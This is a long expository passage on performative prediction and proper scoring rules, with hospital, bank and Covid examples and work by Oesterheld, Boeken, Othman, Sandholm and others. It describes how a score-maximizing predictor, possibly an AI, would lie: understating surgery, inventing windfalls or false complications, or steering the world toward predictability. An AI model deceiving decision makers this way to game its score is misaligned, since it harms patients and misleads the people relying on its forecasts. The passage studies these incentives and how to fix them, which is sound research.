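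A predictor can also overstate an action with a much smaller loss in its score when the decision maker cares a great deal about an unlikely outcome. Suppose a company chooses projects by expected profit and rejects any project below $2 million. The predictor prefers a project that always earns $1 million, so it reports a 99% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of $101 million, which gives an expected profit of $2 million. Under the quadratic rule, this lie lowers the predictor's expected score by 0.0002, compared with 0.125 for overstating the drug to get past the hospital's floor. The lie is also hard to disprove, because even if the forecasts were true, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no windfall in 300 such projects.

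A predictor can disguise the free lie in a similar way. It can report the true success rate of surgery but add a small, false chance of a fatal complication. A cautious hospital may reject surgery because of that risk, and a reviewer would find the forecast much easier to believe than a claimed 4% success rate.

### How high the stakes could be

Hudson warns that a predictor that makes the world more predictable could, in the worst case, threaten human survival, because "a dead human is more predictable than a live one". The hospital examples support one part of this claim, that a predictor optimizing only its score would accept any amount of harm for a small gain, because harm to patients doesn't affect the score.

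The rest of the claim also assumes that some action available to the decision maker would lead to the catastrophe, and that the decision maker would be willing to take it. An honest forecast of mass death would deter almost anyone, even if every alternative looked worse, so the predictor would need to hide the deaths. Hiding them would reduce its accuracy if the forecast covers deaths, but not if the decision maker asked only about something else, such as next year's electricity demand, which would be very easy to predict if no one survived.

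The predictor must also choose its forecasts for their effects on its score, and the largest gains from a simpler world would come from later forecasts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023), which Hudson cites, mostly assumes a predictor that makes each prediction as good as possible and never uses one prediction to make later ones easier. Such a predictor would have no reason to simplify the world to raise its future scores. It could still have a reason to lie about surgery, because the whole gain from that lie comes from the score on a single forecast.

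## What happens when a forecast changes the outcome it describes?

The hospital's forecasts affect patients only by determining which treatment they get. Many forecasts are a single figure with no list of actions attached, and these can change outcomes too. A forecast of high inflation can lead people to buy goods early, which pushes prices up. A navigation system that names the fastest route can fill that route with cars. In 2020 the computer scientists Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced the term performative prediction for forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where "I apologize" is a performative sentence because saying it carries out the act.

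### Forecasts that come true once announced

Let f(p) be the probability distribution over outcomes after the predictor announces p. For a weather forecast, f(p) doesn't depend on p. A fixed point is a forecast with f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after people have heard it and acted on it. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because a forecast that becomes false on publication is a poor guide to what will happen. A situation can have one fixed point, several or none.

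Their example with several is a newspaper that publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes p, the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which equals p only when p is 10%, 60% or 90%. The newspaper would be right if it published any of these. The 60% figure is precarious, because publishing 65% would raise the chance to 66%, and a newspaper that kept correcting its figure would end up near 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both pass a calibration test, although far more banks would suffer runs under the 90% forecast.

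Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij give a case with no fixed point. A forecaster announces the chance of a wave of Covid-19 cases. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast is above one half and do nothing otherwise. Distancing always prevents the wave, which otherwise always comes. Any forecast above one half therefore leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many, so no forecast is accurate once announced. Under the quadratic scoring rule, the forecaster scores best by announcing exactly 50%, the least informative forecast, and the wave then comes for certain.

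This can happen only because the policy changes abruptly at one half. If f is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one fixed point. Suppose policy makers instead became steadily more likely to act as the forecast rose, from never at 0% to always at 100%. The chance of a wave would then fall smoothly from 100% to 0%, and at some point it would equal the forecast.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts in hospitals. When a model predicts a high risk of readmission, the prediction prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, so it turns out wrong. When a model predicts death, doctors can be led to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies as predicted. Scoring on accuracy alone therefore favors the second model, even though it contributed to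 a death and the first helped a patient.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and his colleagues studied models whose use changes the data they are later applied to. They called a model performatively stable if it has the lowest error on the data its own use produces, so retraining it on that data would give the same model. They called a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each candidate model is tested on the data its own use would produce.

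Let θ be a model's parameters, D(θ) the data that result from using the model, and Risk(θ, D) its average error on data D. A stable model θ* minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ*)), where the data stay fixed as θ varies. An optimal model minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)), where the data change with θ, so it can reduce its error partly by changing the data.

For example, suppose a bank charges borrowers more when it predicts a higher chance of default, and higher payments cause more defaults. In a large group of similar borrowers, a prediction of p leads to a default rate of 0.24 + 0.6p. The stable prediction is 60%, since 60% of the borrowers then default, and its average squared error is 0.24. If the bank predicts that every borrower will default, 84% do, and the average squared error falls to 0.16, the lowest possible. This prediction is 16 points too high and leads to 24 more defaults per hundred borrowers than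 the stable one, but its error is lower because the borrowers' outcomes are more alike and therefore easier to predict.

The optimal model's error is never higher than a stable model's, and most researchers in the field treat it as the better target. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) noted that stable models can be far from optimal and developed methods for finding the optimum directly. Kehrenberg and colleagues also call the optimal model typically more desirable because of its lower error, and they list only practical drawbacks. A bank can confirm that a model is stable from the data that result from using it, but to confirm that the model is optimal, it would have to know what data every other model would produce.

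Whether the optimum is desirable depends on what the loss function measures. A company that cares only about money, and whose loss function measures money, has good reason to include the model's effects on customers. But when the loss function measures only accuracy, including those effects rewards the model for making people predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore prefer stability, and they believe they were the first to link it to honesty.

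Fybish and Susnjak describe a related dispute, drawing on work by Khosrowi. On what Khosrowi calls the appraisal view, a model's influence can be good. On the mitigation view, modellers should predict how people will respond and adjust the model to cancel the effect. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the appraisal view may let modellers' values undermine a model's credibility, while the mitigation view may give up benefits, such as hospital stays avoided because of a high-risk prediction.

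Stability is also a weak guarantee, because it means only that the data a model brings about will not contradict it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that actively shape the data while making predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, which roughly means that no efficient test can tell them apart. It then asks whether such predictors are valuable. A newspaper's forecast of a 90% chance of a bank run, for instance, could prove accurate because publishing it helped cause the run.

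### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually wrong

With two outcomes, a little calculus explains why maximizing the score leads away from fixed points. The predictor's expected score after announcing p is the height, at f(p), of the tangent to G at p:

G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p).

As p changes, this expression has slope G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p), where f′(p) measures how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. Unless the best report is 0 or 1, the slope there must be zero, so

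p − f(p) = f′(p)G′(p)/G″(p).

The left side is the forecast's error. It is zero only where the forecast has no influence or G is flat, and for the quadratic and logarithmic rules G is flat only at 50%. Otherwise, moving the forecast slightly away from the fixed point can change the outcome in a way that raises the score in proportion to the size of the move, while the loss in accuracy grows only with its square.

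Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem. For any forecast that gives every outcome some chance, they construct a situation in which it is the only fixed point but another report has a higher expected score. Their proof begins with a world in which every forecast comes true, where a more extreme forecast scores better because G is convex. They then shift the outcome probabilities slightly toward the chosen forecast, so that no other forecast comes exactly true. If the shift is small enough, the more extreme forecast still scores better. Exceptions are also rare. For a smooth response picked at random from a broad class, the probability is zero that a best-scoring report is a fixed point, leaving aside reports that rule out an outcome.

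In the bank example, forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected quadratic score of 0.82. If the newspaper's predictor announces that a run is certain, the chance of a run rises to 94.6% and the expected score to 0.89. The logarithmic rule severely penalizes a certain forecast that proves wrong, so the best report under it is about 97%, after which the chance of a run is about 94%. Under either rule, the predictor scores best by making a run very likely.

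The size of the error depends on how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under the quadratic rule, the best report's error is at most the steepness of the response times the report's distance from 50%. They also show that if the steepness never exceeds L, and L is less than 1, the distance between the best report and the fixed point is at most L/(1 − L) times the report's distance from 50%.

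Suppose an event has a 60% chance when the forecast is 60%, and its chance moves by 0.4 points for every point the forecast moves. The forecast that scores best is then 80%, and the event happens 68% of the time. That forecast is 12 points from the event's actual chance and 20 points from the fixed point of 60%, the largest distances the two limits allow. If the chance moves by only 0.2 points per point of forecast change, the best-scoring forecast is 63% and the event happens 61% of the time.

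Forecasts over more outcomes have errors of similar size. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes whose probabilities responded linearly to the forecast, with the responses generated at random. Across 948 runs, the average error was about as large as that of a forecast 7 percentage points too high on one outcome and 7 too low on another.

### A partial repair for two outcomes

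A decision maker can shrink the error by choosing a scoring rule for which G′/G″ is small at every forecast. An exponential curve, G(p) = e^(Kp), has G′/G″ = 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. With two outcomes and a known limit on the steepness of the response, a large enough K makes the error as small as the decision maker likes.

The exponential rule achieves this by making accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. To keep the error within 1 point when L is 0.4, K must be 40. A small misreport near 67% then lowers the predictor's expected score almost 800 times as much as the same misreport near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues note that it would be unrealistic to offer a human predictor millions of dollars at one probability and a few cents at another, and that an AI model trained this way might predict badly wherever the stakes are low. They also prove that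 every rule with the same guarantee has this imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

An honest predictor would still have an incentive to favor some fixed points over others. Under the rising exponential, its expected score would be higher with a 90% chance of a bank run than with a 10% chance. The newspaper could reverse this incentive by using a falling exponential, but it would have to know in advance which fixed point it wanted.

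With three or more outcomes, no rule can do the same. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any limit on the steepness of the response, there is some level of error that no proper scoring rule can rule out. When the influence is small, this error is roughly proportional to the influence. This is roughly because G must curve sharply compared with its slope. With two outcomes, a forecast can only move along a line, and an exponential curve is sharp enough. With three, a forecast can also move sideways, across the slope, and no convex function curves sharply enough in every direction at every forecast.

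### What audits add

In Chan's model of audits, a forecast can change an event's probability in one of two ways. Under drift, the probability moves toward the forecast, as with inflation. Under reversion, an extreme forecast moves the probability toward 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain.

Drift is the linear response in the example with the 60% event. If the event's original probability is p and the forecast moves it by α points per point, the best report under Chan's quadratic rule is

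p + α(2p − 1)/(C + 2 − 4α),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1 and the denominator is positive. C measures the strength of the audit, and the expected penalty is C/2 times the squared gap. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.4, the best report is 80% without audits, 63% when C is 2 and 60.4% when C is 20. The gap never quite closes, because for a tiny lie the gain is proportional to the lie and the expected penalty only to its square.

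Chan proposes paying the predictor a flat amount and auditing it, instead of scoring its accuracy. Lying then gains the predictor nothing and risks a penalty, so it does best to report honestly.

The auditor must still know the truth, but under reversion it isn't clear what should count as the truth. Chan uses the event's probability before anyone heard the forecast. Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of winning. In Chan's model, announcing 90% lowers the chance to 64%. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is about 78%. Without audits, a predictor under the quadratic rule would announce about 70%, and the candidate would then win 83% of the time. An auditor would have to decide whether an honest predictor should have said 90% or 78%.

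### Forecasting each action separately

The Covid forecaster can escape the dilemma by giving two probabilities, one for a wave if policy makers impose distancing and one for a wave if they don't. In the example from Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, the correct probabilities are 0% and 100%. Policy makers compare them and impose distancing, and few people fall ill. The first forecast comes true, and the second would have come true if policy makers had done nothing. Climate scientists already publish forecasts in this form when they project global temperatures under different pollution scenarios.

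Boeken and colleagues call an outcome forecast-invariant, given the action, if its distribution for each action is the same whatever the forecaster announces. In symbols,

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where Y is the outcome, A is the action and do(F) means that the forecaster announces F. When this holds, the right-hand side is the one correct forecast. Their Theorem 1 concerns causal diagrams, in which arrows mark what may influence what. It proves that the following statements about a diagram are equivalent:

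- every situation that fits the diagram has a correct forecast for every action;
- in every such situation, the outcome given the action is forecast-invariant;
- once the action is known, the diagram leaves no open path between the forecast and the outcome.

If a diagram leaves such a path open, at least one situation that fits it has no correct forecast, though others may still have one.

A forecast that is conditional on an action can still change the outcome it describes. It can do so directly, as when a patient reads a gloomy forecast for an operation and recovers more slowly because of it. It can also do so when a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose surgery works for 80% of robust patients and 40% of frail ones, the two groups are equally common, and only the surgeon can tell them apart. If the forecast success rate for surgery is above 70%, the surgeon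 operates on everyone and 60% of the operations succeed. If it is 70% or lower, the surgeon operates only on robust patients and 80% succeed. No forecast success rate can therefore match the actual one.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a similar limit in lending. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate and so make default more likely. The bank might solve this by predicting the risk at each rate. But applicants who know about the model may also change their payment patterns to look like safer borrowers, and predicting the risk at each rate does not prevent that.

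Forecasters have also tried to avoid performativity by forecasting over shorter periods. Boeken and colleagues cite a 2021 Covid-19 project by Bracher and others, who chose time horizons short enough that they expected changes in public health policy to have little effect on the figures.

### What separate forecasts leave open

Even if forecasts affect the outcome only through the action, they still affect which action people choose. In the Covid example, both outcomes were certain, so the forecaster had no reason to mislead. But suppose distancing prevented a wave 60% of the time and a wave was 95% likely without it. These are the same odds as for the hospital's surgery and drug, so a forecaster who maximized an accuracy score would claim that distancing almost never works. Boeken and colleagues likewise find that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to elicit correct forecasts even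 under forecast-invariance.

The action's description may also leave out details that the forecast can influence. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. If the forecast for one restaurant is that the professor won't enjoy the meal, they may go there anyway but order something cheap, and then not enjoy it.

The company choosing between solar and wind could have the same problem, because "build solar" doesn't specify a budget. If the predictor forecasts a poor result for solar, the company may still build it but spend less on maintenance, which makes a poor result more likely. The false forecast about surgery was never tested because no patient had surgery, but the company does build solar, and its records match the forecast.

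Hudson proposes describing actions in more detail, which leaves the forecast less to influence but makes the list of actions much longer. Twenty restaurants with fifty dishes each make a thousand possible lunches. Hudson shows that the decision maker can search such a list efficiently by splitting it in half, asking for a forecast for each half, keeping the better half and repeating. Ten rounds are enough for a thousand lunches. The professor could also add detail at each round, choosing first a cuisine, then a restaurant and then a dish. These questions are also loosely worded, because the forecast for a group of lunches depends on which one the professor will finally choose. Hudson proves that the predictors still have no reason to mislead, but the proof relies on a scheme that scores them against each other.

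Some details are settled only after the decision. A hospital can specify the operation, the surgeon and the aftercare in advance, but not how hard the surgeon will try to save the operation if it starts to go wrong. A surgeon who has read a forecast that the operation will probably fail may give up sooner.

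## Can a different scoring rule make honest forecasts pay best?

The hospital could keep the max rule and its single predictor, and change only the formula that scores a forecast against the outcome. In 2010 Othman and Sandholm worked out what this can achieve when each action either succeeds or fails. Some formulas give honest forecasts about the chosen treatment the best expected score and lead the hospital to the better treatment. But all of these formulas must give a higher score after a success than after a failure, whatever the forecast was, so the predictor gains a stake in whether the treatment succeeds.

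### Honesty about every action

Othman and Sandholm prove in Theorem 1 that under the max rule, no score can strictly reward honesty about every action. As with the company's forecast about wind, the forecast for an action that isn't chosen is never tested. If two predictors agree about surgery and disagree only about how much worse the drug is, each expects the same score from either one's honest table, so honesty can't be strictly best for both.

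The hospital therefore has to use a weaker standard, such as Othman and Sandholm's quasi-strict properness, which Chen and colleagues describe. A scoring rule meets this standard if the predictor scores best only by leading the decision maker to the best action and accurately reporting that action's chance of success. The forecast for the drug can be wrong, as long as it is lower than the forecast for surgery.

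### Why success has to pay more than failure

Suppose the better treatment works with probability b and the worse one with a lower probability q. An honest predictor expects a score of G(b). A predictor that reports a probability below q for the better treatment, and is honest about the other, expects G(q). Honesty is strictly better only if G(b) is greater than G(q). The hospital doesn't know b and q when it chooses the rule, so this has to hold for every pair with b greater than q. G must therefore rise with the chance of success, as Othman and Sandholm show in their Theorem 5.

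A proper rule with a rising G is also enough to ensure that no table has a higher expected score than an honest one. Whatever table the predictor reports, the hospital gives one of the treatments. Because the rule is proper, the predictor's expected score is at most G of that treatment's true chance. This is at most G(b), because G rises and no treatment's true chance exceeds b. An honest table has an expected score of exactly G(b).

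Theorem 6 follows because a symmetric rule gives a 75% forecast after a success the same score as a 25% forecast after a failure. G(0.75) therefore equals G(0.25), so G can't be increasing. This excludes the quadratic and logarithmic rules, which are both symmetric.

Under a proper rule, the scores for success and failure lie on the tangent to G at the reported forecast, so the score after a success minus the score after a failure equals the slope of G there. If G rises everywhere, a predictor always scores higher when the treatment succeeds, even if it gave the treatment only a 5% chance of working.

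### The one-sided rule

Othman and Sandholm give a simple rule of this kind. If the predictor reports p for the chosen action, its score is 2p − p² after a success and −p² after a failure. A predictor that believes the chance is q expects

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

The last form shows that the honest report p = q is best and that G(q) = q², which rises with q. Under the logarithmic rule, the predictor preferred the action with a 0.25 chance of success to the one with a 0.5 chance. Under the one-sided rule, it has these options.

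| Report for the better action | Report for the worse action | Action taken | Predictor's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | better | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | worse | 0.0625 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | worse | −0.005 |

The lie in the second row still doesn't lower the predictor's accuracy, but it now leads to an action that is worth less to the predictor.

The one-sided rule scores a forecast by minus its squared error, as ordinary accuracy scoring does, and adds a bonus of 1 if the action succeeds. The score is therefore 1 − (1 − p)² after a success and −p² after a failure. On the larger scale of the quadratic rule used so far, the same bonus is 2.

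A bonus smaller than 2 fails in some cases. Adding a bonus of 1 for success to the quadratic score was enough to make the predictor prefer solar at 2/3 to wind at 1/10. But if two treatments work 20% and 5% of the time, a bonus of 1 gives honest expected scores of 0.88 and 0.955, so the predictor prefers the worse treatment. With a bonus of 2, the scores are 1.08 and 1.005, so it prefers the better one.

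No bonus works in every case for the logarithmic rule, because the slope of G, ln(q/(1 − q)), falls without limit as q approaches zero. But a hospital that knew every treatment worked at least 5% of the time could use a bonus of 2.95.

### Selling shares in the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer study decisions that can have more than two outcomes. A predictor recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, and the decision maker always follows the recommendation. The decision maker gives each outcome a number, its utility, and wants the highest expected utility. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that every scoring rule that makes the predictor recommend the best action amounts to selling the predictor shares in the result.

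Suppose a company that cares only about profit offers a predictor shares that each pay $1 for every $1 million the chosen project earns. The first share costs one cent, and each further share costs one cent more than the last. If the predictor expects a project to earn $3 million, each share is worth $3 to it, so it buys 300 for about $450 and expects to receive $900, a gain of about $450. If the company chose a project with an expected profit of $2 million, the predictor would buy 200 shares and expect to gain only about $200. It therefore recommends the better project, and the company can work out the expected profit from the number of shares the predictor buys.

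In symbols, if the predictor reports an expected utility of μ and the outcome has utility y, its score is

f(μ)y − g(μ),

where f(μ) is the number of shares and g(μ) is their total price. The number of shares can't be negative and can't fall as μ rises. The price of the last share bought has to equal μ, so that the predictor stops buying at the right point.

The one-sided rule is a case of this. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. The predictor buys 2p shares (fractions are allowed) and pays p² in total. The share price starts at zero and rises steadily by 0.5 per share, so it reaches p at the end of the purchase.

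| Reported chance of success | Shares | Total price | Score after success | Score after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0975 | −0.0025 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.4375 | −0.0625 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.99 | −0.81 |

The same reading explains what is wrong with the quadratic rule. Its slope is 4p − 2, so a forecast of 25% gives the predictor minus one share, which is in effect a short position that gains if the action fails. Oesterheld and Conitzer's result rules out a short position at any forecast.

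The decision maker can also give the predictor some free shares. This helps when every action is unlikely to succeed, because the one-sided rule then gives the predictor little reason to care which action the decision maker takes. An honest predictor's expected scores for actions with 2% and 1% chances of success differ by only 0.0003. One free share raises the difference to 0.0103.

Selling shares also makes overstatement expensive. Suppose a project always earns $1 million, but the predictor reports an expected profit of $2 million by inventing a 1% chance of a $101 million windfall. Under the quadratic rule, it loses almost nothing. Under the share scheme, the report makes it buy 200 shares for about $200, and those shares pay $200. It roughly breaks even, whereas an honest report would have gained it about $50.

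### Why only the expected utility can be strictly rewarded

The predictor in the share scheme reports one number and has no reason to describe the rest of the distribution carefully. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in their Theorem 3.1 that every score that leads to the best recommendation has this limit. The argument is easiest to follow with a project that can lose $1 million, break even or earn $1 million. Consider three beliefs about it, all with an expected profit of zero:

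- safe: the project is certain to break even;
- gamble: a loss and a profit are equally likely;
- mixed: all three outcomes are equally likely, which is the same as a 1/3 chance of the safe project and a 2/3 chance of the gamble.

The honest expected score has to be the same for all three. If it were higher for the safe project than for the gamble, the company could face a choice between the safe project and a very slightly improved gamble. The company would prefer the gamble, but the predictor would still expect a higher score from the safe project and would recommend it. Let X be the shared score.

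Suppose a predictor reports the mixed distribution. If it believes that report, its expected score is X, which is 1/3 of the report's expected score on the safe project plus 2/3 of its expected score on the gamble. Neither of those two scores can exceed X, because an honest report about either project has an expected score of X and no other report can have a higher one. Since their weighted average is X, both must equal X. A predictor that knows the project is safe therefore expects the same score from reporting the mixed distribution as from reporting honestly.

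The company therefore can't use such a score to strictly reward honest reports of the project's risk or of the chance of any particular outcome. When there are only two outcomes, the company loses nothing more, because the chance of success determines the whole distribution.

The same reasoning explains why the payment has to be a straight-line function of utility. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, consider a predictor whose pay is the exponential of the profit. A guaranteed profit of 3 would then pay about 20, while an even chance of 0 or 5 would pay about 75 on average. The predictor would recommend the gamble, although the gamble's expected profit is only 2.5.

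A decision maker can still strictly reward accuracy about anything the recommended action doesn't affect. Oesterheld and Conitzer's model includes evidence that the decision maker sees privately before acting, such as the results of a hospital's own blood tests. The hospital can score forecasts of those results with the ordinary quadratic rule, because the predictor can't make the results more predictable by recommending a different treatment.

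### Asking for a recommendation

Chen and colleagues start from the decision maker's preferences. In their simplest example, the company offers one predictor a percentage of its profit and asks whether to build solar or wind. They then ask which decision makers can design a score that always leads predictors to recommend the option the decision maker would prefer.

Their Theorem 5.3 gives the exact condition. The decision maker must be able to rank outcome distributions with a convex function that gives a higher value to any distribution it strictly prefers. If there is such a function, the decision maker can use it as G in the standard formula for a proper rule. The predictor's honest expected score then ranks the actions as the decision maker does. Conversely, the honest expected score of every rule is convex, so if some rule always produces the right recommendation, its own G is such a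 function. (The theorem also requires the function to have a tangent everywhere, including at the edges.)

Anyone who maximizes expected utility meets the condition, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities and linear functions are convex. This includes a risk-averse company, which counts a large loss as worse than an equal gain is good. A hospital with one dose and two equally ill patients does not meet the condition if it would rather draw lots than give the dose to either patient outright. It then prefers a mixture of two distributions to either one alone, and no convex function ranks distributions that way.

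The theorem also covers a decision maker who wants predictability for its own sake. If a company preferred actions with higher Σq², the ordinary quadratic rule would produce the recommendation it wanted. Steering toward predictable actions is a problem only because almost no one has those preferences.

Chen and colleagues add that if the convex function has no straight stretches, the predictor also does best by reporting the full outcome distribution of the action it recommends. The example of the safe project and the gamble doesn't meet this condition. A decision maker who maximizes expected utility is indifferent between the two, so any function that ranks actions correctly for that decision maker has a straight stretch between them.

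### A small payment for accuracy

The proof about the safe project relied on a gamble that was only very slightly better. If the decision maker knows that its options always differ by more than some minimum, it can do better. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* uses this in its Theorem 4. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij put utility and an ordinary proper score on scales from 0 to 1, and suppose that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than Δ. The decision maker pays

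utility of the outcome + Δ × accuracy score.

A predictor that steers the decision maker to a worse action loses more than Δ in utility and gains at most Δ in accuracy. It therefore wants the decision maker to take the best action. Among forecasts that lead to that action, the accuracy payment strictly rewards an honest forecast of everything that might follow.

The surgery works 90% of the time, with recovery equally likely in any of nine weeks, and the drug works 40% of the time, always in the first week. Under the quadratic rule alone, the predictor gained by making surgery look worse than the drug. If the hospital pays the predictor 1 for a recovery and sets Δ at 0.1, the predictor expects 0.955 from surgery and 0.476 from the drug. It therefore leads the hospital to surgery and has a reason to report the weeks accurately.

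The hospital has to be right about the minimum difference. If the drug worked 87% of the time, the predictor would expect a score of 0.959 from it, slightly more than from surgery, and would distort its forecast again. The hospital would then lose 3 recoveries per hundred patients. Such a mistake can never lose the hospital more than 10 recoveries per hundred, though, because the predictor never gives up more than Δ in utility for accuracy.

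Boeken and his colleagues suggest that a decision maker might know the minimum difference for a single high-risk, high-reward choice, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. With many options, the minimum difference has to be tiny. If a thousand possible lunches have utilities between 0 and 1, they can't all be more than 0.0011 apart, so the accuracy payment would be about a thousandth of the utility payment.

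### What the decision maker gives up

All these rules need a number for each outcome. This is easy for a company interested in profit, and any decision maker that uses the max rule must already have a way to compare outcomes. But the numbers used for payment have to match the ones used for the decision. Suppose a hospital pays by the one-sided rule for survival but also cares about disability. Surgery saves 90% of patients and leaves 40% of the survivors disabled, while the drug saves 85% and disables nobody. If the hospital values survival with a disability at half of survival without one, surgery is worth 0.72 and the drug 0.85, so honest forecasts lead it to choose the drug. But the predictor expects a payment of 0.81 if the hospital chooses surgery and 0.72 if it chooses the drug. It therefore reports that surgery disables no one, so that the hospital chooses surgery. This lie doesn't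 reduce its payment, because the hospital doesn't score it on disability.

The predictor's interest in the result can also distort forecasts that influence the outcome directly. Suppose a patient's chance of recovery is 50% plus a fifth of the forecast, because hope aids recovery. A forecast of 62.5% would prove correct. Under the one-sided rule, the predictor gets its highest expected score by forecasting 83%, after which 67% of patients recover. More patients recover than under the accurate forecast, but the hospital is given a forecast that overstates their chances.

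A predictor can also gain by lying when the decision maker doesn't simply take the action with the better forecast. Suppose the hospital operates only if the forecast for surgery is at least 65%, and otherwise gives the drug. If surgery works 60% of the time and the drug 5%, an honest forecast leads the hospital to give the drug, and the predictor's expected score under the one-sided rule is 0.0025. If the predictor instead forecasts 65% for surgery, the hospital operates and the expected score is 0.3575. This lie benefits patients if recovery is all that matters, but the hospital may have set the threshold because of drawbacks of surgery that the score leaves out.

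Boeken and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that this problem is general. They consider scores that depend on the forecast for the action taken and on its outcome, and they make no assumption about how people respond to forecasts. Even if forecasts affect outcomes only through the choice of action, no such score, apart from trivial ones such as a flat payment, ensures for every possible response that honest forecasts have the highest expected score. Their proof uses a response in which honest forecasts lead to an action that has a low expected score even when forecast honestly, while a slightly false forecast leads to one with a high expected score. If the false forecast is close enough to the truth, the predictor prefers it. The one-sided rule works because the hospital commits to the max rule.

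Shi, Conitzer and Guo worried that predictors in a market, rewarded for accuracy, might sabotage a product launch to make their forecasts come true. A predictor that holds shares in success has no reason to do this, because it never gains from failure. But it does gain from anything that raises the measured result, including changes to how the decision maker measures it. This is a serious drawback for the AI designs described earlier, whose developers want a predictor with no interest in what happens.

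The one-sided rule can also make payment awkward, because the predictor owes money after every failure. Adding 1 to every score fixes this when failure is worth 0, but a company's losses may have no fixed limit. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that simple profit shares can't work if the law protects the predictor from losses, and that a predictor who learns that the project will probably lose money may want to withdraw. Neither problem arises if the company can always walk away without a gain or loss.

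The size of the share also matters when the predictor has to do research. A predictor that already knows the answer needs only a tiny share to recommend the best action. But if a study costs it $100,000 and would raise expected profit by $1 million, it will pay for the study only if its share is at least 10%. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a company that knows nothing about what its predictor could learn or at what price. They measure how far the company falls short of an ideal in which it chooses the research itself and only reimburses the cost. With one predictor, the company minimizes the worst-case shortfall by giving away half the profit. The shortfall is then at most half the expected profit from the ideal research.

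### Compensating the predictor for its preferences

Instead of giving the predictor a stake in success, the hospital might try to design payments that cancel the predictor's preference for predictable treatments. Craig Boutilier designed such payments in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* for predictors with their own interest in a decision. In his example, a company's chief strategy officer asks a division head how likely a new product is to be in high demand. If the forecast is high enough, the company will fund the product's development, which would increase the division head's influence.

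Boutilier proposes paying the predictor an ordinary proper score minus whatever the decision is worth to the predictor. If funding is worth 0.3 to the division head on the scale of the score, the officer deducts 0.3 whenever the company funds the product. The division head's total gain then equals the proper score, so an honest forecast is the best choice. Boutilier proves that, in his model, only payments of this form make honesty best. The officer may also have to pay extra to persuade the division head to take part.

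The officer needs only a rough idea of the division head's preferences. If the officer knows what each decision is worth to the division head to within δ, the division head can gain at most 2δ by lying. Under the quadratic rule with two outcomes, a report that is wrong by x lowers the expected score by 2x², so a lie can benefit the division head only if it is within √δ of the truth. If δ is 0.01, that is ten percentage points.

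The hospital would have trouble copying this scheme because, as with the extra payment for building solar, the right deductions depend on the success rates it is paying the predictor to reveal.

Boutilier's limit on the size of lies also fails here, because he assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast. Under that assumption, demand for the product has the same distribution whether or not the company funds it, and a false forecast always lowers the expected score. But a false forecast about surgery doesn't lower the predictor's score if the hospital gives the drug. Even if errors in the deductions left the drug ahead by only 0.001, the predictor would still report that surgery works 4% of the time.

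Compensation is more promising when the decision maker knows how predictable each action is without knowing how good it is. Suppose a farmer is choosing between two kinds of wheat and pays a predictor minus the squared error of its yield forecast. Long records show that the first wheat's yield has a standard deviation of 10 and the second's has a standard deviation of 2, but nobody knows what either average will be on this farm. An honest predictor expects −100 if the farmer plants the first and −4 if they plant the second. If the farmer adds 100 for the first or 4 for the second, the predictor expects zero either way. This can't work for a treatment that succeeds or fails, because the variance, q(1 − q), depends on the success rate q, which is what the hospital wants to know.

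A hospital that treats many patients can estimate the variance afterwards instead. Boeken and colleagues propose a penalty that does this. If n patients have a treatment with a forecast of f, and a fraction r of them recover, the penalty is

(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the observed success rate, minus an estimate of how much of that squared gap is due to chance. On average, it is exactly (q − f)², where q is the true success rate and f is the forecast. With two patients and a forecast of 60%, the penalty is 0.16 if both recover, 0.36 if neither does and −0.24 if only one does. If the true rate is 60%, these average to zero when weighted by their probabilities. An honest forecast therefore has an expected penalty of zero for every treatment, however hard its outcome is to predict.

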